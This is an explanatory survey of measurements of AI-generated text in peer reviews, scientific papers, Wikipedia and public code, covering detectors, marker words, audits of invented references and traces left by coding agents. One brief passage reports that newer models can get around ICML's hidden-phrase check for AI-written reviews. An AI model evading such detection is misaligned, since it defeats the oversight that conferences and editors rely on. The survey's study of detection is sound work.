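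Saha and colleagues also argue that the 21% figure for ICLR 2026 probably overstates the share of fully generated reviews. If people had written all the other reviews and then had a model polish them carefully, the correction formula would lower the estimate only to 19%. But when reviewers attach the paper or don't tell the model to preserve their content, the model often adds points of its own, and Pangram labels around 20% of the results as AI. In the extreme case where all the other reviews were polished this way, the estimate would fall to about 1%.

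The remaining disagreement is about what counts as AI-generated. When a model turned a person's key points into a review, the text grew from 163 words to 679 on average. Such a review is AI-generated by the definition used here, since a model wrote most of it. But the judgment may still be the reviewer's own, so the 21% is better evidence about who wrote the reviews than about who assessed the papers.

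Conferences have responded by looking for other evidence. ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to flag suspicious reviews for its area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee each paper's review. It would act only if the chairs found concrete faults, such as false claims or invented references. ICML's hidden phrases don't depend on writing style, but some survey respondents said the method was already obsolete because reviewers and newer models can get around it.

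### Do models change scores and decisions?

The choice of LLM policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates or average scores at ICML. Under the no-LLM policy, 27.0% of the randomized papers were accepted, compared with 26.5% under the limited-use policy. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews under the limited-use policy were 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings.

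In contrast, *The AI Review Lottery* found that ICLR 2024 reviews flagged by GPTZero gave scores 0.14 points higher on average than unflagged reviews of the same paper, on a scale from 1 to 10. Russo Latona and colleagues then matched papers that had one flagged review with similar papers that had none and whose other scores were identical. Papers with a flagged review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and 4.9 points more likely if their other scores were borderline.

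These results are compatible, because the trial measured the effect of a policy and not of using a model. Suppose AI use raises a reviewer's score by d points, and the policy affects scores only by changing how many reviewers use AI. Then:

effect of the policy = d × change in the share of reviewers who use AI

Among the randomized reviewers, the limited-use policy raised scores by 0.002 points (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071). Pangram's labels suggest that the policy increased AI use by 12.8 percentage points, in which case d could be as high as 0.071 / 0.128, or 0.55 points. The survey suggests an increase of 69 percentage points, which would limit d to 0.10. The ICLR effect of 0.14 points is equivalent to about 0.08 on ICML's shorter scale, which is below both limits, so the trial can't rule it out.

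The ICLR study did not randomly assign reviewers to use AI, so comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers. Liang and colleagues found more AI text in reviews from people with low confidence, who may avoid harsh scores whether or not they use a chatbot.

The effect on scores probably also depends on how reviewers use the model. Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient mainly toward weaker papers. When they had models write reviews with no human input, the scores were too close together to separate good papers from bad ones. Reviewers who worked with a model were much less lenient than the model alone. A policy that mostly permits explanation and polishing could therefore leave scores unchanged, even if letting a model write the whole review would raise them.

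*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares how well human and AI reviews predict the final decisions at ICLR 2026. Among 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time using human scores and 71% using AI scores. Part of that gap may come from averaging over more human reviews, because it narrowed to 80% and 75% for papers with at least two of each. Area chairs may also have given less weight to reviews that looked AI-generated.

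### Are reviewers making the same criticisms?

Conferences ask for several reviews of a paper partly because different reviewers notice different problems. Reviewers who consult similar models may all list the same ones. To test for this, Gusev had a small model, GPT-6 Luna, extract the criticisms from each review and group those that describe the same problem. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises six problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is 1/6, or about 17%.

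Average overlap at ICLR rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. The number of criticisms per review hardly changed, but a third review added 5.46 new problems to those in the first two, down from 6.12. Overlap also rose in the latest data from NeurIPS, ICML, F1000 and PLOS.

Several checks connect part of the increase to AI use:

- In 2026 and 2027, two reviews that MELD flagged overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. GigaCheck's flags gave a gap of 5.4 points.
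- Similar wording explains little of this. When a model rewrote pairs of old human reviews but kept their points, overlap rose by less than one point.
- Reviews with high MELD scores from before ChatGPT did not overlap more than others, so the detector doesn't simply pick out reviewers who make common criticisms.
- Three other models repeated the extraction and grouping on a smaller sample. All of them found a rise between 2026 and 2027, of 8 to 10 points.

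AI-flagged reviews don't account for the whole rise, because overlap between unflagged reviews also increased, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some reviewers in this group may have taken ideas from a model and written them up themselves, as the appendix results suggest, but Gusev did not test this. ICLR also changed its review form for 2027 to ask for "critical" strengths and weaknesses, which could have steered all reviewers toward the same major problems. No check isolates the effect of that change. The grouping step also has no human benchmark, so the direction of the rise is more certain than its size.

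More overlap between reviews could be worth accepting if the criticisms improved, but the evidence on quality is mixed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite a comparison of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Even when AI reviews are excellent, a second one from the same model adds little, and an area chair who sees two reviewers agree may not realize that both consulted that model.

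Labeling AI reviews would address that last problem. King and Worthington note that the AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In the ICML survey, 53.9% of respondents supported trying something similar, either for every paper or only for authors who opt in, while 29.9% opposed it.

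## How much of the research literature is written with models?

Authors face looser rules than reviewers do. According to Gray, by the end of 2023 publishers were settling on letting authors use language models if they acknowledged it. But a search of two large databases found fewer than 500 papers from that year that acknowledged using them, so researchers have to estimate AI use from the papers themselves.

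Holzwarth and colleagues applied the many-word method described earlier to 1.19 million English-language papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. They estimate that 89% of papers and 68% of abstracts from December 2025 showed signs of LLM-assisted writing. For 2025 as a whole, the figures were 77% and 53%.

| Part of the paper (December 2025) | Whole part | Random 255-word passage |
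|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| The four main sections together | 89% | 40% |

A long section gives authors more chances to use a model, so the researchers also compared passages about as long as an abstract. AI use was twice as common in passages from the Discussion, where authors interpret their results, as in passages from the Methods. The estimate also depends heavily on whether papers or passages are counted. As the bottom row shows, about nine in ten papers had signs of AI use somewhere, but only four in ten passages did.

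The estimates vary even more by country than by section. For full papers from 2025, they were 85% in South Korea, 82% in China and 80% in Taiwan, but 39% in the United States and 28% in the United Kingdom. The combined share was 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for the rest of the world. Many researchers use models to translate drafts or correct their English, which probably explains much of the gap.

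The lowest estimates are also the least certain. In 2022, 91% of British papers already contained at least one of the marker words, so AI could make a visible difference only in the other 9%. The standard error is 7 percentage points for the UK and 11 for France and Australia, but only 2 for China. The order of the countries at the bottom could easily change, but errors of this size can't explain the 54-point gap between China and the UK.

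### Why estimates for 2024 range from 9% to 52%

Holzwarth and colleagues also collected earlier estimates. Those for 2024 are mostly much lower than their own.

| Collection | Text | Method | Estimate for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature portfolio (September) | Abstracts | Mixture of human and AI word frequencies | 9% |
| Dimensions, a database of all fields | Full papers | Frequency gap | 12% |
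| PubMed | Abstracts | Frequency gap | 14% |
| Dimensions, OpenAlex and PubMed Central | Full papers | Frequency gap | 16% |
| arXiv computer science (September) | Abstracts | Mixture of human and AI word frequencies | 23% |
| PubMed Central | Abstracts | Many-word method | 31% |
| Elsevier, MDPI, Frontiers and PLOS | Full papers | Overlap of old and new marker-word rates | 36% |
| PubMed Central | Full papers | Many-word method | 52% |

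A frequency gap is the share of papers that contain a marker word minus the share expected without AI. It doesn't count AI-assisted papers that would have contained the word anyway. In biomedical abstracts from December 2025, the gap for "these" was 17 percentage points. Correcting for the uncounted abstracts raises the minimum share of AI-assisted abstracts to 25%, and combining many words raises the estimate to 68%.

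The 12% and the 52% don't contradict each other, because a frequency gap gives only a minimum estimate. The length of the text also affects the result. When Gray counted papers with at least two of eight marker words, the surplus for 2024 was 12.2% in full texts and 1.4% in titles and abstracts. The mixture estimates are shares of sentences, not of papers.

The many-word estimates are less certain than their standard errors suggest. The 89% estimate has a standard error of only 3 points, but that doesn't account for the possibility, discussed earlier, that people have picked up the models' vocabulary.

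### Touched by a model or written by one?

In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, citing the amount of AI-generated material among them. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak tested this reasoning. They used a language model to separate review and position papers (called reviews below) from all others, then ran Pangram on a sample of abstracts from each month.

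In 2025, Pangram flagged 43.3% of arXiv's review papers and 23.3% of its other papers as AI-generated. But reviews are a small part of arXiv. The researchers estimate that arXiv received 4,783 AI-generated reviews and 26,801 other AI-generated papers that year, so a ban on all reviews would have removed only about 15% of the AI-generated papers.

The word-frequency method gave a smaller difference, 28.2% against 18.9%, and needed a large correction because it had attributed to AI 13.1% of reviews and 1.9% of other papers from 2020 to 2022. Pangram flagged none of the papers from those years.

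These figures come from abstracts, and an author may use a model only for the abstract. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 57.9% of them. If papers count as AI-generated only when both the abstract and the full text are flagged, about 26% of reviews and 16% of other papers from 2025 were AI-generated. This test misses papers with a human abstract and an AI-generated body, though these are probably rare.

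One study finds AI in 77% of biomedical papers from 2025, and the other finds it in 16% of ordinary computer-science papers from the same year. The results differ mainly because the studies count different things. A biomedical paper counts if a model left enough marker words anywhere in it, even if the model only polished the Discussion. A computer-science paper counts only if Pangram classifies both the abstract and the paper as a whole as AI-written. The 89% is therefore not the share of papers that AI wrote. Differences between fields are unlikely to explain the gap, because computer scientists were early and heavy users of these models.

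Researchers also report using AI more for editing than for drafting. Among 5,229 researchers surveyed in spring 2024, 28% had used AI to edit a paper and 8% had used it to write a first draft, according to the surveys that Holzwarth and colleagues collected. Reported use has grown quickly. In 2023, 21% of 1,659 recent authors said they used models to help write manuscripts. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used them for writing assistance.

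Holzwarth and colleagues see the Wiley result as good support for their estimates. However, surveys measure the share of researchers who use models, which can be lower than the share of papers with AI-assisted text. If 30% of researchers used a model for everything they wrote, and five researchers each wrote part of a paper, 83% of such papers would contain AI-assisted text. Surveys can also overstate the share of papers, because somebody who used a model for one paper out of ten may still answer yes. The rough agreement is reassuring, but we can't use it to determine whether the true figure is 60% or 90%.

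### References to works that don't exist

Invented references are a sign of AI use that doesn't depend on writing style. Language models sometimes produce a convincing reference, with authors and a journal, to a paper that doesn't exist. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for computer science references and found that 14% to 95% were invented, depending on the model. An author who looks up each reference will catch the invented ones, so any that reach publication suggest that somebody used a model and didn't check.

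In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large indexes of scholarly work and matched 95.1% of the references. For the rest, they used a language model to remove non-academic sources and correct badly extracted titles, then searched again. They looked up any references still unmatched in Google Scholar.

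Some references failed this test even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the failure rate in older papers as a baseline and count only the increase above it. They estimate that by August 2025, invented references made up 0.39% of all references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts preprints in social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

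Maxim Topaz and colleagues used a different test in *The Lancet*. They checked only references that carried an identifier, such as a PubMed number, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). If the identifier led to a different work, they searched four databases for the cited title. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

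The two audits give very different estimates of how many references in PubMed Central are invented. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have 51 references on average, so a rate of 0.27% means about 14 invented references per 100 papers. Topaz and colleagues found about 0.5 per 100 papers in late 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from the 28.5 million references that Topaz and colleagues skipped. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so invented references are especially likely to be among those skipped. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if authors now cite more real works that the indexes don't cover. The upward trend is therefore much better established than the rate itself.

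Smaller studies of computing conferences, where researchers checked suspicious references by hand, also found increases:

- Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 1.61% of papers at eight AI and security conferences in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% in the five years before. The older figure shows that people produced many such errors without AI.
- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half were at EMNLP 2025, the most recent one.
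- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references at a computing-education conference in 2025 and 17 at the same conference in 2026.

### False alarms about false references

Automatic checks can badly exaggerate the number of invented citations. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to nothing. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrected this to 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. The original software had extracted the references from PDF files, which often garbled their identifiers and made real works look invented. The new audit used the papers' source files.

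Nine of the 13 invented references mixed details of a real work with false ones, such as made-up authors. Two of them had the real work's identifier, so a program that only checked whether the identifier worked would have accepted them.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five reference checkers on 33 faulty references and 71 good ones. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the faulty references but also flagged 36 of the good ones. At those error rates, if 0.39% of references were invented, as estimated for arXiv, fewer than one flag in 100 would point to an invented reference. A journal could use such a tool to decide which references to look up, but not to reject papers automatically.

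### What invented references reveal about AI use

Several findings link the increase in invented references to language models. These references are more common in arXiv subfields with more estimated AI writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with stronger signs of it. They are also spread across many papers, and 91% of the affected papers in Topaz and colleagues' audit had only one or two. This pattern is what one would expect if authors accept a few of a model's suggestions without checking them.

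The increase in invented references began in mid-2024, over a year after marker words started to spread. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, Topaz and colleagues point out that papers take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication. But preprints appear almost at once, and invented references in them also rose most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that authors first used models mainly to improve their prose, and began relying on them to find literature when search features arrived.

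Counting invented references can't show how many papers authors wrote with AI, because the count also depends on how often models make up references and how often authors check them. If models make up fewer references, the count could fall even as AI writing becomes more common.

### Do later papers cite them again?

Safeguards fail to stop most invented references in manuscripts. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in arXiv submissions get past the moderators. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in Topaz and colleagues' audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*.

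Later papers repeat some of these references. Topaz says that other papers, including systematic reviews that inform medical care, already cite some of the nonexistent works. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), the education researcher Ben Williamson describes finding a growing number of papers that cite an article he never wrote. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar has more and more entries for works that seem to exist only in other papers' reference lists.

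However, a repeated false reference doesn't prove that one author copied another. Models build false references from real authors, journals and common keywords, so two authors who ask similar questions may get the same one. A repeated error also doesn't prove that AI was involved. The most repeated error that Xu and colleagues found, in 16 papers, was a wrong title for a real paper. It probably came from OpenReview's citation button, which supplied that title. Tay notes in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that references to nonexistent works circulated before language models, and describes one with 43 citations in Google Scholar.

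None of these studies measures how often authors copy an invented reference from an earlier paper, and the checking methods make this hard to measure. Zhao and colleagues accept a reference as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite a work with the same title, so they will miss an invented reference that enough papers have copied.

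## How much of Wikipedia is written by models?

Wikipedia's English edition is stricter than academic publishers. Since March 2026, it has banned editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions. Each article's public history shows who added each sentence and when, but usually not whether they used a chatbot. Researchers therefore have to estimate AI use much as they do in reviews and papers.

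### New articles in August 2024

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran GPTZero and Binoculars on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They set each detector's cutoff to flag about 1% of a negative control of 2,965 articles from before March 2022. GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles (5.36%) and Binoculars flagged 96 (3.3%). Subtracting the 1% from GPTZero's rate leaves 4.36%, which is the study's estimate of the share with significant AI-generated content.

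The two detectors flagged 45 new articles in common, compared with about five expected if their flags were unrelated. Among the older articles, one flagged 39 and the other 31, with no overlap. Most of the 45 shared flags are therefore probably correct.

The 4.36% is a lower bound because it leaves out the AI articles that the detector missed. Brooks and colleagues didn't estimate how many it missed, since they would have had to simulate all the ways editors use models.

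The overlap between the two detectors gives a rough estimate of the total. Excluding expected false alarms, GPTZero caught about 127 AI articles and Binoculars about 67. GPTZero caught 45 of Binoculars' 67, or 67%. If it caught the same share of all AI articles, there were about 127 / 0.67 = 190 of them, or 6.5% of the sample. This is probably too low, because different detectors tend to miss the same texts.

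The cutoff for Binoculars may also have been too strict. Binoculars relies on models that were trained on Wikipedia, so older articles can score as unusually predictable. A cutoff that flags only 1% of those articles may flag fewer than 1% of new human-written ones and miss more AI text.

Brooks and colleagues ran the same test on three other language editions:

| Edition | New articles tested | Flagged by at least one detector |
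|---|---|---|
| English | 2,909 | 207 (7.1%) |
| Italian | 3,003 | 206 (6.9%) |
| German | 3,907 | 249 (6.4%) |
| French | 3,138 | 174 (5.5%) |

These figures still include false alarms, which could account for about two percentage points. The lower rates outside English don't show that editors in those languages used AI less, because GPTZero was not designed for German or Italian, and Binoculars misses more AI text in languages other than English.

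On average, the flagged English articles had about a third fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles in general, and far fewer links to other pages. The researchers inspected the 45 articles that both detectors had flagged and found that eight promoted organizations such as restaurants and small businesses, and eight pushed a view on a political topic. One user changed the outcome of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", then used AI to create a new article about it. But other flagged articles were well structured and had good citations, and their creators seemed to know the subject.

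### Translations and bot-written articles

One editor created 57 of the 206 flagged Italian articles by translating them from French Wikipedia. Without them, the Italian rate would fall from 6.9% to 5.0%. Detectors can flag machine translation because the wording is machine-generated, even if people wrote the original article and chose its sources.

Some editions also contained huge numbers of machine-written articles long before ChatGPT. The first Wikipedia bot created articles from US census results, according to *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025). The paper also reports that programs generated over half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that one user automatically generated more than a million articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition. Brooks and colleagues mention millions of such pages in the Cebuano and Swedish editions.

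A typical bot of this kind takes a row from a database, such as a village's name, district and population, and inserts the values into fixed sentences. It can repeat an error in the database or produce thousands of nearly identical pages, but it can't make up a plausible history for the village, as a language model can.

A claim that machines wrote most of a Wikipedia edition may refer to bots rather than language models. Bots also make up to 16.5% of edits to English Wikipedia, but most of them do maintenance, such as correcting mistakes and linking pages. A detector study of an edition with many bot-written articles would need to remove those articles first or include them in its negative control, because their repetitive sentences could trigger false alarms.

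### Korean Wikipedia's tagged edits

Korean Wikipedia has an unusually clear record of one kind of AI use. In 2025, one of its editors released WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate English articles or draft new ones from web sources. Users are expected to review the result before publishing it. Every edit made with the tool gets a visible tag, so researchers can count these edits without a detector.

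Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* that only 55 editors used the tool in its first ten months, but they produced 11.1% of new articles and 27.0% of the content added to the edition. The share of content is higher because WikiVault articles were substantially longer than others. Most were translations, so these figures aren't comparable with the 4.36% for English. They are also minimums for overall AI use, since text pasted from ChatGPT has no WikiVault tag.

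A few people can account for much of an edition's total, as with the Italian translator. WikiVault's users were mostly experienced editors, but they began to produce more than the community could review. Editors organized extra reviewing and eventually limited use of the tool.

Estimates are much lower for existing articles than for new ones. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2026) estimates the impact of language models at about 1% in certain categories. Most articles in a typical category are older than ChatGPT, so a low share among all articles is compatible with a much higher share among new ones.

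### Do the citations support the text?

Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, tested whether readers can check the claims in AI-written articles against the cited sources, as Wikipedia requires. Its programs bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, which Wiki Education published in January 2026, describes running the AI-text detector Pangram on all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them (5.8%). None of the flagged articles dated from before ChatGPT, and the rate rose every term afterwards.

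Staff then spent a month checking the 178 articles against their sources. Only 7% cited sources that didn't exist, so a program that checked only for that would have passed the other 93%. But more than two thirds failed verification, meaning they contained plausible sentences that cited real, relevant sources without the information in them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

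The review didn't include articles that Pangram had classed as human, so it doesn't show how much worse the AI articles were. Some of the human articles would presumably have failed too. The models have also changed since staff did the checking in summer 2025. But Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports that at a panel in September 2026, its technology chief, Sage Ross, still described the link between a claim and its source as "where AI usually completely breaks down". Ross added that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources.

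In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began checking participants' edits almost as they made them and emailing those whose text Pangram flagged. Based on the earlier trend, it had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles, but Pangram flagged such text from only 5%. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (July 2026) reported that the flagged share of students' contributions, including drafts, peaked in spring 2025 and then fell to just above 10%.

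The warnings probably contributed to the drop, but there was no comparison group of students who didn't receive them. Some students may also have learned to disguise AI text, and Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much Pangram misses.

AI text also enters Wikipedia through the sources that editors cite. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that the French news outlet Next identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated, and that Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references and footnotes pointing to 2,187 of them. People may still have written the Wikipedia articles and some of the pages they cite. No detector could identify an AI-generated source from the Wikipedia text alone.

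### From a deletion rule to a ban

English Wikipedia's volunteers set its rules through public discussion, and they have tightened the rules on AI text in three steps:

- **August 2025.** Editors adopted a rule that lets administrators quickly delete AI-generated articles that meet certain criteria, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports. Deleting an article normally takes a longer discussion.
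- **Late 2025.** A short guideline told editors not to use language models to create new articles from scratch. It didn't cover additions to existing articles.
- **March 20, 2026.** Editors accepted a ban on using models to generate or rewrite article content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and support was overwhelming, as Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports.

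The ban has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest changes to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. The policy originally allowed "refinements", but by March 27 it allowed only "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Editors may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under a separate guideline.

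Language models can introduce the same errors when translating articles as when drafting them. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes a dispute over OKA, an organization whose paid translators use language models. Editors allowed its work to continue but decided to block any OKA translator who receives four valid warnings within six months for content that fails verification.

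Other editions set their own rules. In February 2026, almost two thirds of voters on German Wikipedia supported a ban on articles generated with language models, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. German Wikipedia does allow machine translation and the use of AI to find errors and do research.

### How editors find AI text

Volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find and repair AI-written passages. They maintain a public list called "Signs of AI writing", which includes promotional words such as "breathtaking", overuse of "moreover", and curly quotation marks where Wikipedia uses straight ones. Each sign is weak evidence by itself because people write this way too. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), an account of the volunteers' work, explains that the list is advice, not policy.

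The project's guide recommends using such signs to choose which sentences to check. The volunteer then opens the cited sources, looks up who added the passage and examines that person's other recent edits. In an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*, volunteers found AI-written paragraphs that cited real German and French sources, but the sources were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

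Quick deletion requires stronger evidence. The rule, G15, applies to pages with clear signs that a model generated them and nobody properly reviewed them. A typical sign is a chatbot's reply to its user left in the article, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". A high detector score isn't enough. The March guideline also requires more than stylistic signs before editors can be sanctioned, because some people write like language models.

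Since September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned people who paste text with metadata from a major chatbot. Its developers acknowledged on Wikimedia Phabricator, where they track their work, that the metadata is unstable, so the warning will sometimes fail to appear.

### Why surviving articles understate AI use

Deletion makes the surviving articles a biased sample of those submitted. Suppose people post 1,000 new articles in a month, and models wrote 100 of them. Editors delete 60 of the AI articles and 90 of the 900 human ones. Of the 850 that remain, 40 are AI-generated, so a perfect count would give 4.7%, less than half the 10% share among submissions.

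Deletion also changes which AI articles remain. The most obvious cases are easiest for both editors and detectors to catch, so suppose a detector would have flagged 90 of the original 100, including all 60 that editors deleted. It would catch only 30 of the remaining 40, and its sensitivity would drop from 90% to 75%. A researcher who still assumed 90% would estimate an AI share of 3.9%, even if the detector never flagged a human article.

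Both problems affect the 2024 estimate. Brooks and colleagues took their sample from Wikipedia's list of new pages, which omits deleted pages. Editors or bots had put warnings on most of the 45 articles that both detectors flagged, and administrators later deleted some of those articles. If the researchers had done the same study a few months later, they would probably have found a lower share for August 2024, even though AI use in that month had not changed.

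For the same reason, a fall in the AI share after the new rules wouldn't prove that people were submitting less AI text, because editors may be removing more of it. Deletion isn't always consistent, though. Wiki Education proposed deleting several articles because models had made up the content, but other editors objected and kept them.

Wiki Education's data come closer to measuring what people write because the organization checks their text almost immediately, including drafts in private work areas called sandboxes. Of its 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025, only 314 (22%) concerned live articles, and staff removed the text in those cases, so a later scan of live articles would have found almost none of this material. But most of the alerts came from early exercises that students never meant to publish, so counting them all would overstate how much AI text people try to add to the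 encyclopedia.

Researchers could save every new article as soon as it appears, run a detector on the saved copies and record which articles editors later delete. The share flagged as AI-written among all the saved articles would show how much AI text editors have to deal with, and the share among those not deleted, how much is left for readers.

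## How much public code do models write?

Many programming tools label a model's work, much as WikiVault tags its edits on Korean Wikipedia. Most public software projects use Git, a program that stores each saved set of changes, called a commit, with an author, a date and a short message. Coding agents, which let a model edit files and run tests by itself, often add their names to the commit. Researchers measure AI-generated code mainly by searching for these labels, because they can do so across millions of projects without analyzing any code.

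### Four kinds of trace

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories from GitHub and similar sites for four kinds of trace, using snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026.

| Trace | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | The agent OpenHands commits under its own name and email address | Misses agents that commit under a developer's name |
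| Commit-message signature | A line saying that Claude Code generated the commit | Developers can switch it off |
| Author-name tag | The tool Aider adds "(aider)" to the developer's name | Some developers leave out the tag |
| Configuration file | A file called CLAUDE.md gives Claude Code instructions about the project | Shows that somebody set up the agent, but not what it wrote |

An agent can be common by one measure and almost absent by another. In the December 2024 snapshot, only four projects had a configuration file for Aider, but a search for its name tag found 355 developers and 25,215 commits. GitHub Copilot had configuration files in 92,276 projects but left hardly any traces in commits.

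The largest gap was for Claude Code. In the October 2025 snapshot, a search for its bot account found 28,154 commits. Adding commits with a Claude signature in the message raised the total to 850,157. The bot account search found only 3.3% of that total, and using it alone would have ranked Claude Code fifth among agents instead of second.

Some of these matches are wrong. When Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand, every bot-account match was correct, but only 60 of 80 message matches from the October 2025 snapshot were. In a sample from April 2026, 86 of 95 were correct. Searches for name tags also picked up people called Claude. The samples mix several agents, so the error rate for Claude Code alone may differ. But even if a quarter of Claude Code's message matches were wrong, about 645,000 commits would remain, more than 20 times as many as were found through the bot account.

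Configuration files were usually genuine (92% in a sample of 50), but they don't prove that anyone used the agent. In the April 2026 snapshot, 21,078 projects had a configuration file for Claude, and 64% of these also had a commit with a Claude trace. In the rest, developers may have used Claude without its signature or set it up and never used it.

### Commits and pull requests show different agents

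Researchers can also count pull requests. The AIDev dataset lists 932,791 that five agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Khosravani and Mockus compared AIDev with the commits in their October 2025 snapshot.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits with a trace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot's autonomous agent | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
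| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex accounts for by far the most pull requests of any agent but very few identifiable commits, while Claude Code shows the reverse pattern, mainly because their work enters projects differently. A pull request often contains several commits. When a developer accepts it, GitHub can squash them into one new commit, which may no longer carry the agent's name. Code from Codex and Cursor usually arrives this way, whereas Claude Code tends to commit directly and put its name on its commits.

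The few extra months that the snapshot covers don't explain the gap between it and AIDev. Within AIDev's period, commit traces identified 7,102 repositories that used Claude Code, and AIDev missed 79% of them. Commit traces identified only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where Codex had opened a pull request. Either record alone would give a badly wrong ranking of the agents' popularity.

The two records also differ on what agents do. Among Devin's contributions whose titles or messages state a type, new features made up 45% of pull requests and 21% of commits, while fixes made up 27% of pull requests and 46% of commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the difference to how developers deploy an agent. Part of it may have a simpler cause, since a pull request for one new feature can contain several commits that fix bugs in that feature.

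### Code that leaves no trace

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues point out in *Agentic Much?* (2026) that autocomplete tools, which suggest the next lines as a programmer types, leave no explicit trace. Code copied from a chatbot leaves none either, unless the programmer credits the chatbot. Developers can also hide an agent's involvement. For example, Claude Code has a setting that turns off its traces in commits.

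Counts of traces are therefore minimums, apart from false matches. One check gives an idea of how much they miss. *Repository and Issue Characteristics of Early GenAI Adopters on GitHub* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) identified 531 active GitHub users whose public profiles mentioned AI agents or "vibe coding", after removing people who opposed them. In a random sample of 50, only 32 (64%) had any visible trace of AI coding tools in their own repositories. A few of the other 18 may not have used AI to write code, but most of them probably had.

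*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) draws on GitHub's internal records. In November 2025, public traces identified only 24.2% of the people who used autonomous coding agents. Many of the others presumably used them only in private repositories, so traces may miss a smaller share of the AI work in public code than of agent users. Among the users identified by traces, public activity accounted for 72.9% of agent use.

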